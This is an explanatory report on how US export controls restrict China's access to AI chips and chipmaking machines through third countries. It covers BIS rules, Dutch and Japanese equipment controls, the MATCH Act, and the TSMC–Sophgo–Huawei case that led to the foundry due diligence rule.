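# US Control of China's Access to AI Chips and Models Through Third Countries

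## How US export law reaches companies in other countries

US export controls on AI chips limit which foreign buyers may receive the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian technology with military uses. Since October 2022, their main target has been China. But many of the companies that have to follow them are neither American nor Chinese, such as a chip factory in Taiwan or a data center operator in Malaysia. These companies are intermediaries between US suppliers and Chinese users, sometimes without knowing it, and the countries they work from are called third countries.

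### Why Washington controls computing power

Developers train a large AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and they need more chips to serve the finished model to users. This hardware is easier to control than research ideas or software because it consists of physical goods with serial numbers and invoices, while people can email a training idea across a border. Research papers also generally fall outside US export law, as does software published without restriction, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

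The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the present controls in the rule that began them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, run autonomous weapons, model nuclear explosions and watch its own citizens. China also pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, which makes it hard for a seller to tell a civilian order from a military one. A control that applies only when the seller knows of a military use is therefore much less effective, so BIS based its controls on the chip itself and how much it can compute.

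The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) responded to a public commenter who argued that Chinese military systems run mostly on older, domestically made chips that US controls barely affect. The bureau conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do. In the same document, it described the items it targets as "key gateway items", which Chinese companies need and China does not make. That seems the better argument, though it weakens as China learns to make them.

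A law that applied only inside the US would miss most of the supply chain for these chips, which runs through many countries. Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company, designs its processors but has them made mainly by TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Buyers install the finished chips all over the world. As BIS tightened its China rules in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced US AI chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest, according to the National Law Review (2026).

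### Following an item abroad

BIS regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items that are "subject to the EAR". All US-origin goods are subject to the EAR wherever they are, and so is anything inside the United States, even cargo in transit between two foreign countries. An export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country.

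When an American firm ships a server full of Nvidia chips to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, that is an export to Malaysia. If the buyer then sends the server to Shenzhen, that is a reexport to China, and the buyer needs whatever permission BIS requires for China, even if it has no office or employee in the United States. If the buyer instead sells the server to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, and BIS can require permission for that too. A shipment from California to Shenzhen counts as an export to China even if it passes through Singapore.

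Many goods that are subject to the EAR do not need a license. A transaction needs one only if BIS has imposed a license requirement, which makes the transaction illegal without BIS's permission. BIS sets these requirements according to what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

Legal jurisdiction over goods abroad also does not guarantee that US officials can inspect them. BIS may investigate and check shipments in other countries, but its regulations direct its officials to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. If the host government will not help, BIS's main remaining option is to threaten to cut off future supplies.

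### Goods made outside the United States

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product becomes subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content, broadly, as US-origin items that would themselves need a license or a license exception (a standing permission with conditions) to be shipped to the finished product's destination.

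Suppose a Japanese machine sells for $1 million and contains $200,000 of parts that need a license for China. Those parts make up 20 percent of its price, so the de minimis rule leaves the machine outside US jurisdiction. If the parts were worth $300,000, the machine would fall under US jurisdiction. If it went to a country for which the parts need no license, its controlled content would be zero. BIS has also removed the de minimis allowance for particular goods. Some chipmaking machines bound for China are subject to the EAR, with exceptions, if they contain even one US-origin chip of a listed kind.

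Counting parts misses the chip that has no American component in it and could not exist without American know-how. For that BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, of which there are now several versions. A foreign-made item can come under it in two ways:

- Its maker produced it directly from specified US technology or software.
- A factory produced it with essential equipment that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software.

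BIS counts testing machines as essential equipment. A single qualifying machine on a Taiwanese production line can therefore bring a chip under US law, even if the chip has never been in the United States.

Each version of the foreign direct product rule pairs a list of products with a list of destinations, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the bureau needed new versions in 2022 because manufacturers outside the United States use US software, technology or tools to make many of the chips it wanted to control. The version for advanced AI chips at first covered chips bound for China, but now covers chips bound for anywhere in the world.

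The reach of US export law gives foreign firms a reason to avoid American content. Many comments on the 2022 controls warned that the burden on companies reexporting goods could lead manufacturers to design that content out of their products. Ordinary components are easy enough to replace, but chip design software and the most advanced production tools are very hard to replace, which is probably why the rule has held up as well as it has at the top end of the market.

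### Named buyers and what the seller knows

The Entity List names organizations that cannot receive items subject to the EAR without a license, which BIS usually refuses. An organization can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. According to BIS, the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify one.

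In 2015, for example, BIS acted against China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in its TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers. US officials believed the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. BIS adds a footnote to the entries of some listed organizations. The footnote applies a version of the foreign direct product rule, so a factory in Taiwan or Korea may need a US license to supply them.

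A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary or a newly registered firm that is not yet listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended, initially for one year, a rule that extended each listing to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

End-use controls don't depend on a list of named companies. A seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that an item will go to a forbidden use or type of user. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, according to the National Law Review. Sellers must also weigh the information that reaches them in the normal course of business, according to compliance guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before shipping. One added in 2023 concerns a chip factory that receives an order for a powerful chip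 from a company with a Chinese parent.

BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular sale needs a license. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a company must comply with the license requirements even if it receives no such notice. Private companies therefore do much of the work of investigating buyers, and a buyer with a plausible story and clean paperwork may evade the controls without the seller breaking any rule.

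### October 2022: from named buyers to a whole country

Before October 2022, BIS relied heavily on the Entity List and on controls over known military uses. The rule it issued that month required a license to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to any buyer in China, and BIS would presume denial in most cases. BIS expected about 1,600 more applications a year. The rule addressed military-civil fusion because sellers no longer had to guess how a Chinese customer would use the chips.

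The rest of the package dealt with ways of getting the same computing power without buying a controlled chip from America:

- Factories abroad could still supply China, so BIS wrote the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also extended US control over foreign-made goods to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, among them the chip designer Phytium and the AI company SenseTime.
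- A buyer could build a supercomputer from lesser chips. BIS therefore required a license for a broader range of chips and parts when the seller knew they were for a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a cube 35 feet on a side.
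- China could make its own advanced chips. BIS put new controls on chipmaking machines. It also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, even where the goods involved were not subject to the EAR.
- A Chinese firm could design a chip and order it from a factory abroad. BIS required a license to send certain chip designs out of China, pointing to earlier Chinese-designed chips that had ended up supporting the military.

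### October 2023: closing the ways around

A year later BIS had found that chips just below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had controlled. It replaced the old measure with total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Chipmakers' advertised speeds usually include this doubling, so TPP is usually the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips, so a thousand H100s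 have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

Buyers can get around a limit on each chip by ordering more, smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each match one with a TPP of 4,800. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The controls now also cover small chips with high computing power for their size. The 2023 thresholds for chips sold for data centers were as follows.

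| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with denial presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with denial presumed |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS and await a 25-day review |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS and await a 25-day review |

The H100 scores more than three times the top threshold of 4,800. The controls did not cover chips that scored below that threshold and were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so most consumer products were exempt.

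BIS was also worried about chips reaching China through other countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. It extended the license requirement to countries it lists for national security concerns, missile proliferation concerns or a US arms embargo, except close partners. These included the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, among others. BIS would generally presume approval for countries outside the embargoed group (D:5), but the license requirement let it review the buyer first.

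Extending the license requirement to more countries still did not cover a Chinese company buying through a subsidiary in a country such as Germany. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and were operating data centers abroad that contained them. It therefore added a headquarters test, which treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. The same test applies to Macau and the other D:5 countries. A Chinese cloud company's German subsidiary now needed a license for chips that a German-owned competitor could buy without one.

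The test depends on who receives the chips. It was far less clear whether it also covered a Chinese company that only rented time on chips in someone else's data center. In 2023, BIS asked cloud providers for comments on possible customer checks, but it did not issue its rule on rented computing power until November 2026.

The 2023 country list left out Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where imports were climbing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend licensing to almost the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the rule, restored the 2023 country list and added license requirements for those four countries and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final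 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Direct sales to China became somewhat easier when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

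### Producers, hosts and conduits

A third country can matter to US export controls as a producer, a host or a conduit. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan are producers because their companies make chips or chipmaking machines. The de minimis and foreign direct product rules exist largely to reach these companies. Producers are few and depend heavily on American technology, which gives the US government strong leverage over them, but their own governments also have export laws and commercial interests.

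Chips can sit lawfully in a host country's data centers while someone in another country uses their computing power. A customs record can therefore show that a server reached Malaysia and stayed there, but not who is using it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions when the chips are sold, but afterward it depends on the data center operator to know its customers and report honestly.

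Goods, money or access to AI models pass through a conduit on the way to a Chinese user. The law on goods is clear, since an unlicensed reexport to China is a violation whoever makes it, but violations are hard to catch. The EAR give the US much less control over money and model access. Washington regulates investment under separate powers, including a 2023 executive order on American investment abroad. BIS deleted the control-list entry for model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, in the same November 2026 rule. One country can hold more than one of these positions. Singapore, for example, hosts data centers and is also a trading hub.

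Even the rules that name Chinese firms depend on others to carry them out. BIS cannot, on its own authority, search an office in Shenzhen or take back a server there, so listing a Chinese company in practice restricts everyone who might supply it. Suppliers and server hosts are easier to press because they have something to lose, usually next year's chips or their American customers. But they are numerous, often know little about who is behind an order, and answer to their own governments, and a Chinese buyer who loses one can look for another. It is therefore uncertain whether pressure on these intermediaries can achieve what rules aimed at Chinese firms cannot.

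## Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines: asking allies to match US rules

Five companies make most of the machines that advanced chip factories use: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. A Chinese chipmaker with enough of these machines could produce AI chips at home, which would make China much less dependent on Nvidia's. Washington can order the American companies to stop selling. The Dutch and Japanese governments license exports by ASML and Tokyo Electron, so Washington has mostly had to persuade them to adopt restrictions that would reduce their own companies' sales.

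### What the machines do

ASML builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns. The machine projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The factory then etches the pattern into the surface or adds new material, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. Tokyo Electron's machines do much of the coating, etching and depositing. The finest detail a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

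smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the optics collect, and k depends on how well the factory runs the process (0.3 is good). ASML's immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. A film of water under the lens allows a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the machines can print details as small as about 43 nanometers. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, usually with an aperture of 0.33, and can print details as small as about 12 nanometers.

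EUV light is very hard to produce and handle. To produce it, a laser has to hit tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off near-perfect mirrors. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. According to ChinaTalk's 2026 newsletter analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography tools are not.

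Chinese factories can partly make up for the lack of EUV machines by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine. This costs more and yields fewer good chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### Persuading The Hague and Tokyo

In 2019 ASML was preparing to send its first EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American parts made up too little of the machine's value for the US to block the sale under the de minimis rule, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. US officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export license lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article by Amuse on X. Chinese chipmakers instead bought DUV machines, which were still unrestricted.

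The October 2022 US rules restricted American toolmakers' sales to China, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could largely continue theirs. In January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding to narrow this difference, but they never published its terms. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September. Neither country's rules named China, and each government still made the final decision on its own licenses.

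In October 2023 the US went further and claimed authority over two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government then updated its own controls, and in September 2024 ASML announced that licensing of both models would move from the US to the Netherlands. Amuse on X treats this as evidence that pressure works when there is room to negotiate. The example is fair, since the Dutch regained control of the licenses by tightening their own rules.

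In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. They cover even machines that only contain an essential component, such as a chip, that required US technology to make. Since nearly every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, the rules could have covered almost the whole industry. But BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and roughly thirty other countries, while applying the rules to machines shipped from other places, including South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

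The exemption spared the Dutch and Japanese governments from having the United States openly claim authority over their companies' exports, and it gave them a reason to keep their own controls. It also left a gap wherever those controls were looser than the American ones.

### What still reached China

Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they could. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to about €10.2 billion in 2024. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the share fell to 29.1 percent in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20 percent for 2026. Tokyo Electron made more than 40 percent of its sales in China in the year to March 2024, up from about a quarter the year before.

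These figures reflect more than stockpiling. ASML was partly filling old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere postponed theirs, and many of the machines went to factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. But the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also raised their sales to Chinese state-owned firms from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to a House investigation recounted by Amuse on X. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and probably now run more than 300 of them, according to IO+.

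Chip factories also depend on their suppliers after delivery. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' sites to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this at China's advanced factories, but the Dutch and Japanese companies are, even for models they can no longer sell there. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think all the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

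ChinaTalk itself is doubtful. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories if their employers left. Parts are a harder problem because a DUV machine's laser wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser and unauthorized parts dealers might fill some of the gap. Output therefore seems more likely to fall gradually than to stop suddenly, though nobody has tested how long China's factories could maintain ASML's machines on their own.

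### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allies a deadline to match American controls, after which the US would apply its own to their companies. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it, would work as follows:

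1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and factories to control. The list must include all immersion DUV machines. Other tools qualify if China and the other target countries can't make enough to meet 75 percent of their own demand, or can't match the market leader's quality.
2. Allies must require licenses for sending listed equipment anywhere in China, and refuse them. The exception is for existing factories that foreign companies own. Allies must also refuse licenses to supply or service the listed Chinese factories, which include those of the chipmaker SMIC and of Huawei.
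3. Allies have 150 days. The US can extend this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps to comply.
4. If an ally still has not matched the controls, and US officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would harm national security, Commerce must impose the controls itself. It can do so by regulating the ally's machines or by restricting essential parts that go into them.
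5. Commerce can lift its controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened them.

The bill would let the US control foreign products with any American content, as well as products containing chips presumably made with US technology. It would cover a Japanese machine with 20 percent American parts, which the de minimis rule exempts. A company that defied the controls could face fines and lose its access to American technology.

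The House version began along similar lines, but its sponsors narrowed it before the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April. They removed countrywide limits on one kind of etching tool that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) also differs from the Senate bill on timing and servicing:

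| | Senate bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| What triggers US action | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay does harm | Officials do not certify that all allies have complied |
| Servicing at listed factories | License required, with a policy of refusal | License required |
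| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House text gives allies more time but gives US officials less discretion to hold back if they want to avoid a dispute. It also forbids officials from using the extension to accept weaker allied controls.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared the MATCH Act for the final version of the annual defense bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that negotiators had softened its servicing terms, so companies such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. The Trump administration had given technical advice on the bill without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

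### Would it work, and at whose cost?

Supporters argue that the present arrangement hurts American companies without denying China much. If Lam Research can't sell an etching tool to a Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron can, the factory still gets its tool and the American company loses the sale. This commercial argument is weaker for lithography, where no American company competes with ASML, but the security argument is stronger there. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says it would close the gap between allied and American controls. A statute would also prevent a president from trading the controls away in talks with Beijing.

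The Dutch government objects in principle to American rules for Dutch companies' exports, which it told Politico are "unacceptable between partners", as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. European politicians also see a double standard, because Washington has let some American companies sell AI chips to China. The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis said this "doesn't make any sense", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). That complaint is now somewhat weaker, because Nvidia says it has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip the US allows there, and because a companion measure in the defense bill would bar more powerful chips for at least 18 months.

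The cost to ASML is uncertain. Estimates usually put the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in total sales to China could be at risk. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could lose business too, though the Dutch government has led the public opposition.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. His argument is plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are close behind and mainly need customers. It is less convincing for lithography, because China has spent heavily on replacing ASML since long before the bill. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market anyway.

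Foreign toolmakers would also have a stronger reason to stop using American parts. A company can escape the de minimis rule by replacing some of them. Under the MATCH Act, it would have to remove all of them, along with any chip made with American technology. ASML could hardly do that soon, because Cymer makes its lasers in California. A smaller firm with simpler machines might manage it over several years, and the US would then have less control over that firm's exports.

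Some American industry groups also have reservations about the bill. Amuse on X reports that in October the National Foreign Trade Council, the National Association of Manufacturers and SEMI, which represents chip-equipment makers, asked Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments to the defense bill. They warned that technical definitions written into law go out of date and that rigid limits would damage cooperation with allies.

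Amuse on X objects that the bill would stop the president from accepting a good deal. For example, the Dutch might offer to end servicing at China's most advanced factories immediately in return for case-by-case licenses at older ones. That might hurt Chinese AI chip production sooner than a wider ban, but the president would have to reject the offer if it didn't count as equivalent to the US controls. The risk is real, though years of more flexible talks have not closed the servicing gap.

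Washington has tried to force European companies to follow its export policy before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies' European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the situation differs in important ways this time because Washington has negotiated for years and Europe depends far less on selling machines to China than it did on energy. But the Reagan order failed because allied governments refused to cooperate, and they could refuse again.

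The Dutch have already rejected the softer terms on servicing. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the government still wants to stop the bill and would consider how to resist its application if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. Under decrees China issued in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions risk heavy penalties, according to IO+, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

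## Huawei and TSMC: chips ordered through another company

TSMC made AI chips for Huawei until 2020, when BIS barred foreign factories that use American technology from supplying Huawei without a license. Huawei then turned to SMIC in China. But in 2023 and 2024 TSMC again produced large numbers of the main chip in Huawei's Ascend AI processors, apparently without knowing they were for Huawei. The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

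### A Taiwanese chip in a Huawei processor

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* notes that earlier reports had said SMIC made the die.

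TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipments to Sophgo, which had ordered a matching chip, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* says Sophgo was not on a US export list at the time, so a check of its name would not have flagged it. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025 as one of 16 organizations, two of them in Singapore.

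The number of dies is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* estimates it at two million. The House Select Committee on China (2026) refers to "millions" and values the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei's later Ascend 910C processor combines two dies, and Tom's Hardware reports that only about 75 percent of Huawei's AI chips survive assembly. At that rate, two million dies would make about 750,000 Ascend 910Cs.

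TSMC could face a penalty of about $1 billion. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). Applied Materials paid that maximum for sending about $126 million of chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Bosch, the German engineering company, paid only half the value of its illegal sales to Huawei, according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026).

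TSMC's customer was not on the list, which may count in TSMC's favor. In August 2026 the House committee still called the $1 billion penalty "potential", and BIS has not announced a penalty since.

### What a factory can't see

TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. A customer sends it a design file with the pattern for each layer of the chip and orders a number of wafers. TSMC or a separate packaging company then cuts the finished wafers into individual chips and packages them, often with memory chips. Neither the file nor the order shows who will end up with the product. Industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) said Huawei had used proxy firms like Sophgo to place orders on its behalf.

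A buyer in Sophgo's position has to hide its connection to Huawei, because TSMC could not supply Huawei with even a modest chip. If the chip's computing power is above the US limits, the buyer has to hide that too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why it is hard for a foundry to check a chip's computing power. Contracts may forbid the foundry from studying the customer's design file, and even with the file, the chip's performance can be hard to predict. The customer may also send the dies to an outside packaging company, which can combine several less powerful dies into one powerful processor.

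In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with both more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI processors need. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its limits. The warning did not help foundries check what customers told them about those chips.

TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). It could investigate each customer fairly closely, but examining every design would be far harder. In this case TSMC had an unusual clue, because Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at TSMC compared the two chips.

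### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Until then, a foundry could largely rely on what its customer said about a chip. Now it must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip that needs a license. The exceptions are when the designer has trusted status or a trusted company confirms that the product is too small to be one.

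The presumption applies to logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data, if the foundry makes them with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one. (These names no longer measure anything in particular and just identify generations of technology.) It also applies to packaging companies. They and the foundries can overcome it in the following ways:

- BIS has approved the designer. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. US officials consider a company's ownership, its record of following export controls and its ability to prevent diversion, among other things. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't apply, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.
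- The designer counts as "authorized". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the countries that cooperate with the US on export controls, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. It can't have a Chinese parent, and it must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
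- A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and confirms that the product is within the same limits. The original list had 24 companies, including Samsung and TSMC itself.

Foundries don't have to count actual transistors. They estimate the number for each die:

transistors = transistors per square millimeter for the manufacturing process × area of the die in square millimeters

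Suppose a process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, and a customer orders a die of 300 square millimeters. The die has an estimated 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. If a packaging company puts two of these dies into one product, the total rises to 54 billion and exceeds the limit. The foundry knows the process and the size of the die without having to trust the customer, but it needs a reliable packaging company to tell it how many dies went into the product.

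For authorized designers, the foundry must fill in a know-your-customer form and report its sales to BIS every quarter. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on US screening lists, whether anyone seems to be paying too much, and whether a shipping agent is named as the final destination. If a worrying answer remains unexplained, the foundry must investigate before going ahead. BIS gave this work to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few serve a much larger number of designers.

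Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. From then on, a designer will count as authorized for only 180 days after applying.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized, so it would have needed TSMC or an approved packaging company to confirm a low transistor count. Neither could have honestly done so for dies packaged elsewhere.

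### A missing license requirement

The foundry rule specified which chips foundries should treat as controlled, but the worldwide license requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce. Controlled chips bound for China still needed a license. But it was unclear whether TSMC needed one to ship chips to an unknown designer in Singapore, for example.

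In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that this had recreated the conditions Huawei exploited. Jeffrey Kessler, who leads BIS, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be illegal anyway. That offers little protection, because a front company exists to hide the real customer from the foundry.

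Moolenaar, a Republican, also asked BIS to settle the question. He wrote that, to the House committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. The gap may therefore have done little damage, and neither letter identified any chips that had reached China through it.

### Fewer ways out from November 2026

BIS closed the gap on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. A foundry or packaging company now needs a license to send a controlled data center chip anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

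The rule also stops foundries and packaging companies from using a low transistor count to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries. These are China and the other D:5 countries, the countries that BIS lists for national security or missile concerns, and the five countries newly under chip license requirements, such as Singapore and Malaysia. The restriction also applies to designers located elsewhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from these countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere.

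| Home of the designer and its parent | Ways to overcome the presumption before | Ways to overcome it now |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Germany or Japan | Approved or authorized status, or a low transistor count | The same |
| Singapore or Malaysia | Approved status, or a low transistor count | Approved status |
| China | A low transistor count | None |

Before the change, if a Chinese company designed a phone chip with 10 billion transistors, TSMC could package it, confirm the transistor count and ship it without a license. Now TSMC must treat it as a data center chip, even if everyone involved knows it will go into a phone.

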